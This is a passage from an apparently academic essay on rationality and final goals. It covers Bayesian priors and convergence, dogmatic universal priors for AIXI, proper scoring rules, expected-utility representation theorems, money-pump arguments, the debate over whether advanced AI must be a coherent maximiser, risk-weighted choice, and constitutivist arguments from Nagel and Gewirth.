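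Blackburn, in *Review of Thomas Nagel, The Last Word*, accepts much of Nagel's reply to the relativist but denies that it shows as much as Nagel suggests. When someone says that a belief in arithmetic is "just us", we can answer that there is no better arithmetic. This is a good answer, but it is given within arithmetic and does not establish that our minds are in harmony with an order of reasons built into the universe, a picture Nagel finds both appealing and alarming. For Blackburn, saying that it is really an objective fact that 2 + 2 = 4 adds nothing to saying that 2 + 2 = 4. The validity claim does not need Nagel's picture of the universe. Nagel has good grounds for thinking that nobody could make a reasoned case against reasoning as such, but he does not explain what gives logic its authority.

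The argument does not apply directly to final goals. First Things' *The (Very) Last Word*, a review of Nagel's book, notes that Nagel himself finds subjectivism more believable about practical reason than about theoretical reason. A critic has to use inference to question all inference, but a critic who does not care about strangers can still ask whether anyone has a reason to care about them. Doubts about a goal therefore do not refute themselves in the same way.

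### Two reasoners and a barrel

Carroll's dialogue shows that reasoners need rules as well as premises, but it doesn't show which rules. Weatherson (2009), in *Rules, norms and basic knowledge*, observes that Bayesians seem to think one rule is enough. They represent degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them by Bayes's rule. The new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability, multiplied by how probable the hypothesis made the evidence, and divided by the overall probability of the evidence. To use the rule, a reasoner must already have a prior, the probabilities held before seeing the evidence.

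Suppose a barrel contains twelve balls, each either red or white. Someone draws five without putting any back and gets four red and one white. Two people who watched are asked how probable it is that the next ball will be red.

The open-minded reasoner began by treating every possible number of red balls, from 0 to 12, as equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, the probability that the next ball is red after r red balls in n draws is (r + 1)/(n + 2). After four red and one white, that is 5/7, or about 0.71. The certain reasoner was sure from the start that the barrel held 6 red and 6 white balls, so 2 red and 5 white remain, and the probability of red is 2/7, or about 0.29. Yudkowsky uses these two fractions in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*. The open-minded reasoner takes the draws as evidence that the barrel is mostly red, while the certain reasoner thinks they have used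 up most of the red balls. Both obey Bayes's rule, and they disagree only because their priors differ.

If the next two balls are also red, the open-minded reasoner's probability for another red rises to 7/9 and the certain reasoner's falls to 0. If another red ball then appears, the certain reasoner has seen something he considered impossible, and Bayes's rule gives him no new probabilities because it would require dividing by zero. If he had initially assigned even 1 per cent probability to the open-minded reasoner's prior, the seventh red ball would have shifted all his probability to it.

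This suggests that evidence can bring two reasoners together as long as neither has ruled out what the other takes seriously. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a precise version in 1962. In their theorem, two reasoners with priors P and Q watch the same endless series of observations, such as draws from a barrel with each ball put back before the next draw. If every event with probability 0 under P also has probability 0 under Q, then, with probability 1 under Q, the largest difference between the two reasoners' probabilities for any event, including events about the entire future, shrinks towards zero as the observations accumulate. If the condition also holds with P and Q swapped, both reasoners are certain from the start that their opinions will merge.

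The condition fails if one reasoner is sure that exactly half the balls are red and another is sure that 70 per cent are. No series of draws can change either one's mind, so one will always give the next ball a 0.5 probability of being red and the other will always give it 0.7. The condition can also fail when one of the reasoners looks open-minded. Someone who spreads probability evenly over every proportion between 0 and 1 gives probability 0 to any single proportion, including exactly one half. If half the balls are red, this person's forecasts for the next ball will approach those of someone who was sure of one half. But the two will never agree about whether the long-run proportion of red is exactly one half, since one gives this probability 0 and the other gives it probability 1.

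Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not specify how long merging takes, so two people with very different priors may disagree all their lives. It also does not support the convergence claim, because it concerns beliefs, not goals.

### A prior that leaves everything open

A prior that gives some probability to every hypothesis worth considering might avoid these failures. Ray Solomonoff proposed one in the 1960s. It represents hypotheses as computer programs that generate observations, and it gives shorter programs more weight. A hypothesis whose shortest program is n bits long gets a weight of about 1/2ⁿ. The prior is called "universal" because it gives some weight to every pattern that a program could produce.

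A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, just as a text's length depends on its language. Each machine can imitate any other using a translating program of fixed length, so switching machines changes the length of every hypothesis by at most a constant. But a translator of only 20 bits can change the weight of a hypothesis by a factor of about a million. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain why this does limited harm to prediction. When Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence of binary digits that some program generates, the length of that program limits the number of mistakes, so switching machines changes the limit only by a constant. That constant may be enormous on a strange enough machine, but the number of mistakes is still finite.

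No such guarantee exists for an agent that has to act. Hutter had earlier defined AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a universal prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward. Leike and Hutter show that for almost any way of behaving, however poor, some universal prior makes AIXI stick to it. They call such a prior dogmatic.

Suppose the agent's task is to predict binary digits, for a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 otherwise. One poor policy gets every third digit right, and so earns 1/3 per digit on average. Now imagine a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows this policy, but pays nothing ever again once the agent departs from it. Let the prior give this punishing world a weight of 10/11, and share the other 1/11 among all the usual hypotheses. The agent expects about 1/3 per digit if it follows the policy. If it departs, it expects at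 most 1/11, even if the usual hypotheses promise a perfect score. So it follows the policy, although guessing at random would earn 1/2. It also never discovers its mistake, because the punishing world and the normal one look exactly alike to an agent that does not depart from the policy. (An agent that cared only about its next reward would escape, since no later punishment could deter it.)

Another prior, constructed by Leike and Hutter, makes all policies equally good for an agent with a limited lifetime. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a prior that stops a computable version of AIXI from taking any action. Intelligence also becomes relative to the prior. A standard measure scores agents by the reward they would earn across all computable worlds, weighted by a universal prior, and with a suitable choice of that prior, an agent that does nothing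 gets almost the highest possible score.

Agents can avoid some of these traps by exploring more. One good method, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks each hypothesis with the probability it currently assigns to it, then acts for a while as though that hypothesis were true. But Leike and Hutter warn that one exploring agent would have to take actions it expected to be extremely harmful or dangerous. One could instead allow only "natural" machines, perhaps those that need short translators to and from some reference machine, but the same problem then arises in choosing the reference machine.

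Unlike the two travellers at the bridge, who differed only in their values, two versions of AIXI can have the same value function, evidence and rule of choice and still act differently because of their priors. Neither coherence nor a refusal to rule anything out is enough to make them agree. The dogmatic prior may still be irrational, and Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines behind their bad priors unnatural. But judging it irrational requires an additional principle about which priors are reasonable, and nobody has yet stated one that all sides accept.

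### The value of truth and the cost of error

If the evidence and Bayes's rule leave room for different opinions, perhaps values explain some of the differences. William James argued something like this in his lecture *The Will to Believe* (1896). He pointed out that we want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that these aims are separate, because a person could achieve the first by believing everything and the second by believing nothing. James thought that how we balance the two expresses our temperament, and that someone who would rather believe nothing than risk an error is showing a private horror of being fooled.

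James did not put this in numbers, but it is easy to do so. Let R be the value of having a true belief and W the cost of having a false one, and let suspending judgement be worth 0. If a claim has probability p, believing it has an expected value of pR − (1 − p)W. This is greater than 0 when pR > (1 − p)W, and so when

p > W/(R + W).

With R = 1 and W = 3, a person should believe claims with a probability above 0.75. With W = 9, the threshold is 0.9. The reluctant traveller's threshold of five sixths comes from the same formula. If two people agree that a claim has a probability of 0.8, the one with W = 3 will believe it and the more cautious one, with W = 9, will suspend judgement, though neither has misread the evidence. W has to be at least as large as R, or a person would sometimes believe both a claim and its opposite.

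This might show only that values affect the step from a probability to a plain yes or no. The two people in the example agree on 0.8, and they could report that figure and leave it there. Statisticians have designed ways of scoring such reports, called strictly proper scoring rules, under which a person always expects to do best by reporting the probability they actually hold. The best known is the Brier score. If someone reports q, the penalty is (1 − q)² when the claim is true and q² when it is false. For a person whose real probability is p, the expected penalty is

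p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The reporter controls only the term (q − p)², which is smallest when q = p. With p = 0.8, reporting 0.8 has an expected penalty of 0.16, reporting 0.9 has 0.17 and reporting 1 has 0.2. Raising the stakes a hundredfold multiplies all three penalties by a hundred, so 0.8 is still the best report. It is also the best report under any other strictly proper rule, including ones that punish some kinds of error more than others.

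Some ways of raising the stakes lack this property. If we triple the Brier penalty only when the claim is false, the rule is no longer proper, and the person with a probability of 0.8 does best by reporting about 0.57. The person's probability would still be 0.8, so the report would misstate it. James's stakes can therefore influence what people say and which claims they accept without changing their probabilities, which depend on the evidence and their priors.

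Richard Pettigrew argues that values enter earlier, through the priors. The calculation above used p to work out the expected penalty, but in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022), he asks how someone should choose a prior before they have any probabilities to calculate with. He proposes that they consider how accurate each prior would be in the best case, the worst case and the cases between, and weight these according to their attitude to risk. He holds that a range of such attitudes is rationally permissible.

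Suppose a reasoner has one of two barrels, one mostly red and one mostly white, and must choose a prior probability x that it is the mostly red one. Under the Brier score, if x is at least one half, the penalty is (1 − x)² in the best case and x² in the worst. A cautious reasoner who gives the best case a weight of one half or less does best with x = 0.5. A bolder reasoner who gives the best case a weight of 0.7 minimises 0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x², which gives x = 0.7. By symmetry, x = 0.3 would do equally well.

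They then draw a red ball. If 80 per cent of the balls in the red barrel are red, and 20 per cent of those in the white barrel, Bayes's rule raises the cautious reasoner's probability that the barrel is the red one from 0.5 to 0.8. The bold reasoner's rises from 0.7 to about 0.9, or from 0.3 to about 0.63. They still disagree, though more draws would reduce the disagreement.

If Pettigrew is right, what a reasoner should believe depends partly on something like a narrow value, namely how much the reasoner minds being badly wrong compared with how much they enjoy being nearly right. This need not have anything to do with what else the reasoner cares about. Nor does the attitude to risk settle everything, since it gives a bold reasoner no reason to prefer a degree of belief of 0.7 to one of 0.3. An opponent can also deny that all these attitudes are rational, and hold that a person with no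 evidence ought to be cautious and start from 0.5. Pettigrew's result depends on rejecting that demand, and people who think the evidence always supports exactly one opinion will not reject it.

### Evidence about things nobody cares about

On a more ambitious view, all epistemic rationality is a kind of instrumental rationality, and we ought to follow the evidence because doing so is a good means to our goal of having true beliefs. Thomas Kelly criticised this view in a 2003 paper, "Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality". He observed that he has no wish to know the answers to many questions, such as whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, yet strong evidence that Russell was left-handed would still give him a reason to believe it. Sometimes people even want to remain ignorant. Someone who hopes to enjoy a film does not want to know the ending, but still has good reason to believe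 a reliable friend who gives it away. If these reasons came from the goal of having true beliefs, they should disappear when a person lacks that goal, but they remain.

Instrumentalists could answer that everyone has a standing goal of believing truths on any subject. That is hard to accept about the film-goer, who has the opposite goal. Adam Leite made a better reply in 2007 by distinguishing what the evidence supports from what a person ought to believe. The evidence can support the claim that Russell was left-handed whatever anyone wants, but whether a person ought to form a belief about it partly depends on their goals. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, Patrick Bondy similarly places reasons for belief within practical reasoning, as reasons to do something, namely to believe.

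Leite's distinction explains why a person may ignore the question of Russell's handedness without fault. It accounts less easily for someone who sees the evidence that Russell was left-handed but, having no interest in the truth, believes he was right-handed. This person seems to have made a mistake, and an instrumentalist has to say which of the person's goals it frustrates. For human beings, careless belief about trivial matters may quite plausibly spread to matters they care about. But if a mind could confine its carelessness to subjects it would never need, the instrumentalist would have to say that the evidence still pointed to left-handedness but that the mind had no reason to believe it. Kelly holds that the mind would have such a reason, regardless of its lack of interest.

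## The theory of rational choice, with values left open, 1926 to 2023

The two travellers at the bridge wanted different things, but both chose the option with the highest expected value. It isn't obvious that a rational agent must choose this way, or that numbers can represent what an agent wants. In 1926 Frank Ramsey outlined a proof that if an agent's preferences are consistent in certain respects, we can describe the agent as maximising expected value, which economists call expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a simpler result in the 1940s, and Leonard Savage a more general one in 1954. These results place no limit on what the agent wants. So if reason requires these kinds of consistency, the validity claim holds for choice as well as for logic, even if the ends claim is false.

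### From preferences to numbers

Ramsey's difficulty was that beliefs and desires affect choices together. A woman who bets on a horse may think it likely to win, or she may think it a long shot and badly want the prize. As Bradley explains in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, Ramsey separated the two by looking at preferences among conditional arrangements, such as "a concert if the coin lands heads, and a film if it lands tails". His method has three steps:

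1. Find something the woman does not care about in itself, such as how a coin lands. Suppose she prefers a concert to a film, but doesn't mind whether she gets the concert on heads and the film on tails or the other way round. Then she must think heads and tails equally likely.
2. Use the coin to measure her desires. Let the concert be worth 100 and an evening at home 0. If she is indifferent between a film and a coin toss for the concert or home, the film is worth 50 to her. If she is indifferent between a dinner and a toss for the film or home, the dinner is worth 25.
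3. Use these values to measure her other beliefs. If she is indifferent between the dinner and an arrangement that gives her the concert if the horse wins and an evening at home if it loses, she gives the horse a probability of 0.25.

In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott calls Ramsey's theorem "somewhat incomplete". Critics have also questioned its dependence on propositions that an agent doesn't care about, which Ramsey called ethically neutral.

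Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not try to measure beliefs. Their theory, as Fishburn notes, bypasses personal probabilities altogether and considers lotteries whose probabilities the agent already knows. Let X ≻ Y mean that the agent prefers X to Y, and X ≽ Y that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. Let pX + (1 − p)Z be a lottery that gives X with probability p and otherwise gives Z. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists four axioms:

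- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: adding the same chance of a third lottery to both sides does not change a preference. If X ≻ Y and 0 < p < 1, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z.
- Continuity: a small enough chance of something much better or much worse does not outweigh everything else. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.

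According to their representation theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all lotteries X and Y,

X ≽ Y exactly when Σ P(o | X)u(o) ≥ Σ P(o | Y)u(o).

Here P(o | X) is the probability that lottery X results in outcome o, and each sum is a lottery's expected utility.

The function is unique except for its scale and zero point. If u represents an agent's preferences, so does au + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way. If we triple the eager traveller's utilities and add 7, crossing safely is worth 37, staying put 7 and falling −23. The expected utility of crossing is then 0.7 × 37 − 0.3 × 23 = 19, which is higher than the 7 for staying put, so the traveller still crosses.

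This also means we cannot compare one agent's numbers with another's. The 10 and the 2 that the travellers gave to crossing safely measure how much each would gain by crossing, relative to what that same traveller would lose by falling. They don't show that the eager traveller wants to get across more intensely than the other does.

Savage removed the assumption that agents know the probabilities. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he derived both a probability function and a utility function from an agent's preferences among acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. His best-known axiom, the sure-thing principle, is related to the independence axiom. If two acts have the same outcome whenever some event fails to occur, an agent's preference between them should not depend on what that shared outcome is.

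The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mentions that someone's preferences could satisfy Savage's axioms and yet be quite disconnected from the person's actual beliefs and desires. The entry still favours treating the probabilities and utilities derived from those preferences as the person's beliefs and desires, because that seems the best explanation of why the preferences fit together so well.

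### Why the theory looks neutral

None of these axioms depends on what the outcomes are. Suppose a kind person satisfies all four, and a cruel agent has the opposite preference in every case. The cruel agent satisfies them too, and multiplying the kind person's utilities by −1 gives the cruel agent's. So the axioms cannot rule out the cruel agent's goals without also ruling out the kind person's. Bostrom's sand counter and the madman who wants a nuclear war can satisfy them as well.

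This makes the theory attractive to modern Humeans, who want to criticise combinations of preferences without criticising any single one. But the theorem does not imply that anyone ought to satisfy the axioms, which needs a separate argument. The reference article *Decision Theory* describes how philosophers use such theorems to justify maximising expected utility. They state the axioms, argue that rationality requires them, and prove mathematically that anyone who satisfies them has preferences that match some probability and utility function. The best-known argument that rationality requires the axioms is that people who violate them can lose money and get nothing in return.

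### The money pump

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 who could have a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). When the salaries are close, the academic decides by prestige and prefers A to B and B to C. When they are further apart, the academic decides by money and prefers C to A. These preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity.

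Suppose an agent with such preferences starts with A and will pay 1 for any swap it prefers. A dealer can then do the following:

1. Offer C for A. The agent prefers C, so it pays 1 and swaps.
2. Offer B for C. The agent prefers B, so it pays 1 and swaps.
3. Offer A for B. The agent prefers A, so it pays 1 and swaps.

The agent now has A again and is 3 poorer, and the dealer can start over. To conclude that its preferences are irrational, we have to assume that:

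- the agent cares about what it pays, and prefers each swap by a large enough margin to pay for it;
- it does not look ahead to later offers;
- its preferences stay the same throughout;
- at each offer, it considers only the options still open and not how it got there;
- preferences are irrational if they would cause such a loss in some possible situation, even one that the agent will never face.

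Gustafsson needs only an option that is worse in some way the agent cares about and otherwise the same, so the sand counter could lose counting time instead of money. He also argues that it doesn't matter how likely anyone is to meet such a dealer, because whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on which situations they happen to face.

But an agent that knows the three offers in advance can avoid this loss by looking ahead. It can see that if it accepted the second offer, it would also accept the third and end up back with A, 3 poorer. It would rather keep C, so it stops after the first swap. It has then paid 1 for something it prefers to A, which is not obviously foolish.

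Gustafsson therefore uses a pump that works on agents who look ahead. The agent again holds A. The dealer first offers to go away for a payment of 1. If the agent refuses, the dealer will offer B for A, and if the agent refuses that too, C for A. The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would accept C. Refusing B would therefore leave it with C, and it prefers B to C, so it would accept B. So if it refuses to pay, it will end up with B, and it would rather have A and be 1 poorer. It therefore pays 1, although it could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

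The agent might try to avoid this by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. If the agent still prefers C to A at the last offer, keeping A goes against its own preference, which Gustafsson considers irrational. If making the plan caused it to prefer A to C, it avoided the loss only by abandoning its original preferences, which seems to confirm that something was wrong with them. The agent could also value keeping to its plans for its own sake. Gustafsson replies that this would be irrational, because the reasons for making the plan no longer apply by the last offer.

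The last reply relies on more than consistency. An agent that values steadfastness for its own sake has a modest final goal, and Gustafsson says that having this goal is irrational. He acknowledges that restricting what people may prefer departs from a purely formal approach to decision theory.

Gustafsson defends completeness, transitivity and independence with money pumps, but for continuity he finds only something close to a money pump. Someone might prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but refuse to accept any risk of death, however small, for a second candy bar. This person would pay the same price to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of death as to remove a risk a thousand times smaller. Gustafsson finds that irrational, but it isn't a certain loss, since each payment removes some risk of dying.

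### Whether clever agents must maximise expected utility

Some writers on AI safety have used these results to predict how advanced artificial agents will behave. They argue that agents who cannot be described as maximising expected utility are liable to end up worse off in some way they care about and better off in none. Advanced agents will avoid this, they argue, and will therefore maximise expected utility. They often cite "coherence theorems" to support the first premise.

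Thornley examined the theorems cited for the claim that agents who don't maximize expected utility are liable to avoidable losses, and found that none of them states it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't mention losses. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief violate the probability axioms can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but they place no constraint on preferences. The complete class theorem also concerns avoidable losses, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments come closest to establishing the claim, but they aren't theorems, because they depend on assumptions that an opponent can deny. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result could still be called a coherence theorem in a looser sense, since its axioms are a kind of coherence, but it would not show that violating them leads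 to avoidable losses.

Thornley's main objection concerns completeness. Suppose someone must choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. They might well still have no preference, in which case there is a gap in their preferences and completeness fails.

A dealer could try to exploit the gap by offering the album for the egg, then offering the egg back for the album and a dollar. The owner has no preference against either swap, but would be a dollar poorer after both. Thornley points out that the owner can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down, so after giving up the egg, they keep the album. An agent that has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming and looks ahead can follow this policy without ever acting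 against a preference.

Gustafsson has a longer money pump for such gaps, but it assumes that the agent doesn't follow a policy of this kind. He thinks that once the egg is gone, the fact that the agent could have kept it is no reason to refuse the dealer's second offer. He may be right, but Thornley doesn't need to show that rationality requires the policy, because an agent that merely happens to follow it will not lose the dollar. Gustafsson is claiming that certain norms hold for agents, while Thornley is denying a prediction about what they will do, so both could be right. Completeness also matters for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and the version of independence that the representation theorem needs all assume it, though his pump against circular preferences does not.

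Adam Bales also rejects the prediction in "Will AI avoid exploitation?" (2023). According to Harris's summary for the Global Priorities Institute, Bales denies that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding it means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what agents who maximise expected utility will do. The candy bar case suggests a problem with the second claim, since a person can violate continuity without ever accepting a sure loss. A capable system may also remain exploitable in some situations, because removing a weakness may take more resources than it saves if nobody is likely to set up the trades that would exploit it. Even an agent that maximises expected utility could value almost anything, so we would still have to find out what it values to predict what it will do.

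### Maurice's holidays

John Broome raised a deeper problem for the theory's neutrality in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and "Can a Humean Be Moderate?" (1993). He describes a man called Maurice, who is offered two options at a time. Maurice chooses Rome over mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him, home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and mountaineering over home because staying at home would be cowardly. So his preferences seem to be circular.

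Maurice can deny that his preferences are circular. He can say that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but not when it is Rome, so these are two different outcomes. He then has four outcomes, which he ranks from best to worst: home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, and home with cowardice.

This is a sensible defence, but anyone can make the same one. The academic could say that a full professorship chosen over an associate one is a different outcome from a full professorship chosen over an assistant one. If we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, no set of choices violates transitivity, and the axioms exclude nothing. To prevent this, we have to hold that some differences between outcomes do not justify a preference. Broome calls such constraints rational requirements of indifference. But if we accept them, rationality restricts what an agent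 may care about. Broome is arguing against moderate Humeans, who think that reason requires only that preferences be consistent. If he is right, their position is unstable.

Gustafsson accepts that reason can require indifference. He counts two outcomes as the same if and only if reason requires an agent to be indifferent between them. Maurice may care about cowardice, but not about the mere fact that the alternative was mountaineering. A strict Humean therefore can't use Gustafsson's defence of the axioms unchanged. His principle is also a weak form of the ends claim, since it forbids caring about some things for their own sake, though it falls far short of forbidding an agent to want nuclear war.

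A Humean can reply that the agent's own attitudes should decide which differences between outcomes count. If Maurice cares about cowardice, the two ways of staying at home are different outcomes for him. If the academic admits to not caring what the alternatives were, the academic's preferences are circular, and they conflict by the academic's own standards. The axioms then rule out some preferences without requiring anyone to care about particular things.

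Broome anticipated an appeal to preferences of this kind. To know whether Maurice cares about the difference, we need to know his preference between the two ways of staying at home. He can never choose between just those two, because each is defined by a different alternative, so his choices can't reveal the preference. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a preference is just a disposition to choose. Other Humeans can look for different evidence, such as whether Maurice feels ashamed, what he says about his decision, or whether he would pay to avoid being invited to the mountains.

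A drawback of this reply is that choices alone can then never prove that an agent is irrational. Someone who sincerely cared about which options were on the menu, for no reason anyone else could understand, would also escape criticism. But Humeans who agree with Hume that a person could let the world be destroyed to save a finger from a scratch, and make no error of reason, have already accepted stranger preferences than that.

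### Whose attitude to risk?

Maximising expected utility also restricts how an agent may respond to risk. Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that this restriction is too severe, and that agents may differ in their attitudes to risk as well as in their values. For a gamble that gives the better of two outcomes with probability p, her rule is

value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

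The function r represents the agent's attitude to risk. It never decreases as p rises, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the rule gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of 0 or 100 is worth 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25 instead of 50. The agent still believes the chance is one half, but gives less weight to the possibility of doing better than the worst outcome.

In the bridge example, an eager traveller with r(p) = p² would value crossing at −10 + 0.49 × 20 = −0.2, and so would not cross. This traveller would have the same beliefs and utilities as the one who crosses.

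Buchak's rule can also explain a pattern of choices that the economist Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. No utility function allows someone who maximizes expected utility to have both preferences. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second requires it to be smaller.

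With more than two outcomes, Buchak weights each step up in value by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. Let $1 million be worth 1 and $5 million be worth 2, and let r(p) = p². The certain million is worth 1, and the gamble is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, so the agent takes the million. The 10 per cent chance of $5 million is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, and the 11 per cent chance of $1 million is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, so the agent prefers the chance of $5 million.

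Defenders of expected utility point out that their theory already allows for a lot of caution. A person who values a second $50 less than the first will prefer a certain $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. This doesn't explain Allais's pattern, but defenders can add that getting nothing is worse after turning down a certain million because it comes with regret, as it surely does for some people. Buchak replies that an agent may care about how a gamble's possible outcomes are spread, which isn't a feature of any single outcome.

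Gustafsson's defence of independence gives expected-utility theorists a stronger reply, since the agent with r(p) = p² will pay for something it could have for free. Suppose it has a certain $1 million and knows there is an 11 per cent chance that a dealer will later offer to swap the million for a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. If the offer comes, the agent will accept, because the gamble is then worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, compared with 1 for the million. Foreseeing this, the agent treats its present position as Allais's original gamble, worth 0.9901. It will therefore pay a fee worth 0.005 now to prevent the offer, leaving it with a certain 0.995, although it could keep the whole million by refusing the swap.

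Whether this shows that the agent is irrational depends on how we see its relation to its future choices. People sometimes pay to restrict their later choices, and we don't always think them foolish. But this agent learns nothing new that would justify its change of mind, which makes the payment hard to defend. If it could stick to its plan, it would not need to pay, so the dispute is again about resolute choice. Even if Buchak is right, reason does not determine final goals. The rational choice would depend on the agent's attitude to risk as well as on its beliefs and values.

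### The rule that no desire can supply

All of these theories assume that an agent should do what serves its goals, given its beliefs and perhaps its attitude to risk. In "Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality" (1997), James Dreier asked whether this means-end rule could depend on a desire to follow it. A thoroughgoing Humean might hope so, since the rule would then be relative to the agent's goals, like everything else.

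This fails for the man who wants a persimmon, knows that one is on top of the refrigerator and doesn't reach for it. Suppose the means-end rule applies to him only if he wants to follow it, and we give him that desire. He now wants the persimmon and wants to take the means to his ends, and reaching for the fruit would satisfy both desires. But his trouble was that he didn't take the means to something he wanted, and he can fail to act on the new desire in the same way. A third desire, to act on the second, would not help him either. He is like Carroll's Tortoise, on whom Dreier draws, who kept accepting premises without inferring anything from them.

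So the means-end rule cannot get its authority from a desire to follow it. If the rule has any authority, at least one norm of practical reason is not relative to goals, which would support the validity claim for action.

Finlay, who gives up the means-end rule, can agree that no desire could give it authority. Dreier answers that without the rule a person could not act on any reason that their desires give them, so it makes no sense to ask for a further reason to follow it. He doesn't think a moral rule such as "help strangers" has the same status, because a person who ignores strangers can still act on other reasons and can sensibly ask what reason there is to help. Korsgaard's claim that the means-end rule commits us to norms about ends would therefore need a separate argument.

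## Attempts to derive morality from agency itself, 1970 to 2011

Dreier gave the means-end rule a special status because a person who dropped it could not act on any reason. Since 1970 several philosophers have looked for moral norms with a similar status. They start from something no agent can give up, such as acting for a purpose, and argue that every agent must therefore accept certain moral norms or be inconsistent. Kant had argued similarly from the idea of freedom, but most of his successors try to start from facts about action that a Humean would accept.

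Philosophers now call this approach constitutivism, the view that some norms bind every agent because following them is part of being an agent. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, explains that constitutivists must show both that these norms follow from the nature of agency and that we cannot help being agents. If they succeed, the validity claim holds for action, and if any of the norms concern final goals, the ends claim holds too. The persuasion claim still would not follow, because an agent could be committed to a norm but, like Carroll's Tortoise, not accept it.

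### One's own future and other people

Sidgwick had asked why a strict egoist should give up a present pleasure for a greater one later. Thomas Nagel built an argument for altruism on this question in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Suppose a woman will be in Rome in six weeks and will then have a reason to speak Italian. She has a reason to start learning now, even if she has no present desire to. Nagel explains this by saying that she sees the present as one moment among others in a single life. If she accepted that she would have this future reason but denied that it mattered to what she should do today, he argues, she would be cutting herself off from her own future.

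Nagel thinks each of us can also see ourselves as one person among others who are equally real. A man who is hurting somebody might be asked, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" He can imagine not only disliking the treatment but resenting it, which means thinking that the person hurting him would have a reason to stop. Nagel argues that if the man's own pain would give someone else a reason to stop, then his victim's pain gives him a reason to stop now.

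Nagel's more formal version of the argument concerns motivation. When I judge that I have a reason to escape some pain, the judgement normally moves me to act. I should also be able to make the same judgement impersonally, about someone who happens to be me. If the impersonal judgement did not move me, Nagel says, I would not be treating myself as just one person in the world. He concludes that it must move me too, and therefore that it gives me a reason to relieve the pain, whoever feels it.

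An egoist can reply to Nagel, much as Sidgwick's strict egoist could reply to G. E. Moore, that each person has a reason to relieve his own pain. He would say that the judgement that someone has such a reason moves him only when he is the person in pain, because only then is the reason his. Nagel has to insist that an impersonal judgement about reasons must move whoever makes it, and the egoist can fairly ask why. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel himself allowed that some reasons hold only for particular agents.

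The comparison with the future is also weaker than the example of the Italian lessons suggests. Nagel discusses a person who now values risk and strong emotions but expects to value security and status later. It is hard to say that this person must start saving today for a later self whose values he despises. If reasons don't automatically carry over from one stage of a person's life to another when his values change, the comparison gives little support to the claim that they must carry over from one person to another.

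### Gewirth's argument from purpose to rights

Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978) contains perhaps the most explicit argument of this kind. Gewirth conducts it from the point of view of an agent thinking about its own action. At each step he claims that the agent must accept a statement or else contradict the fact that it is an agent. In outline, the agent reasons as follows:

1. I act voluntarily for a purpose that I have chosen.
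2. So I regard that purpose as good, at least in the sense that I find it worth acting for.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatever.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must claim a right to freedom and well-being, which implies that other agents ought not to take them from me.
6. I must claim this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
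7. So I must accept that every agent with purposes has the same right.

Gewirth called the result the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires every agent to respect the freedom and well-being of other agents as well as its own. "Well-being" covers what an agent needs to act successfully, such as life, mental balance and accurate information. Deryck Beyleveld has defended the argument for decades, including in a book that classified and answered the criticisms it had received (Beyleveld 1991). He deliberately keeps the list of needs abstract. In *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?*, he points out that human agents need air of a certain composition, but agents with a different biological makeup might not.

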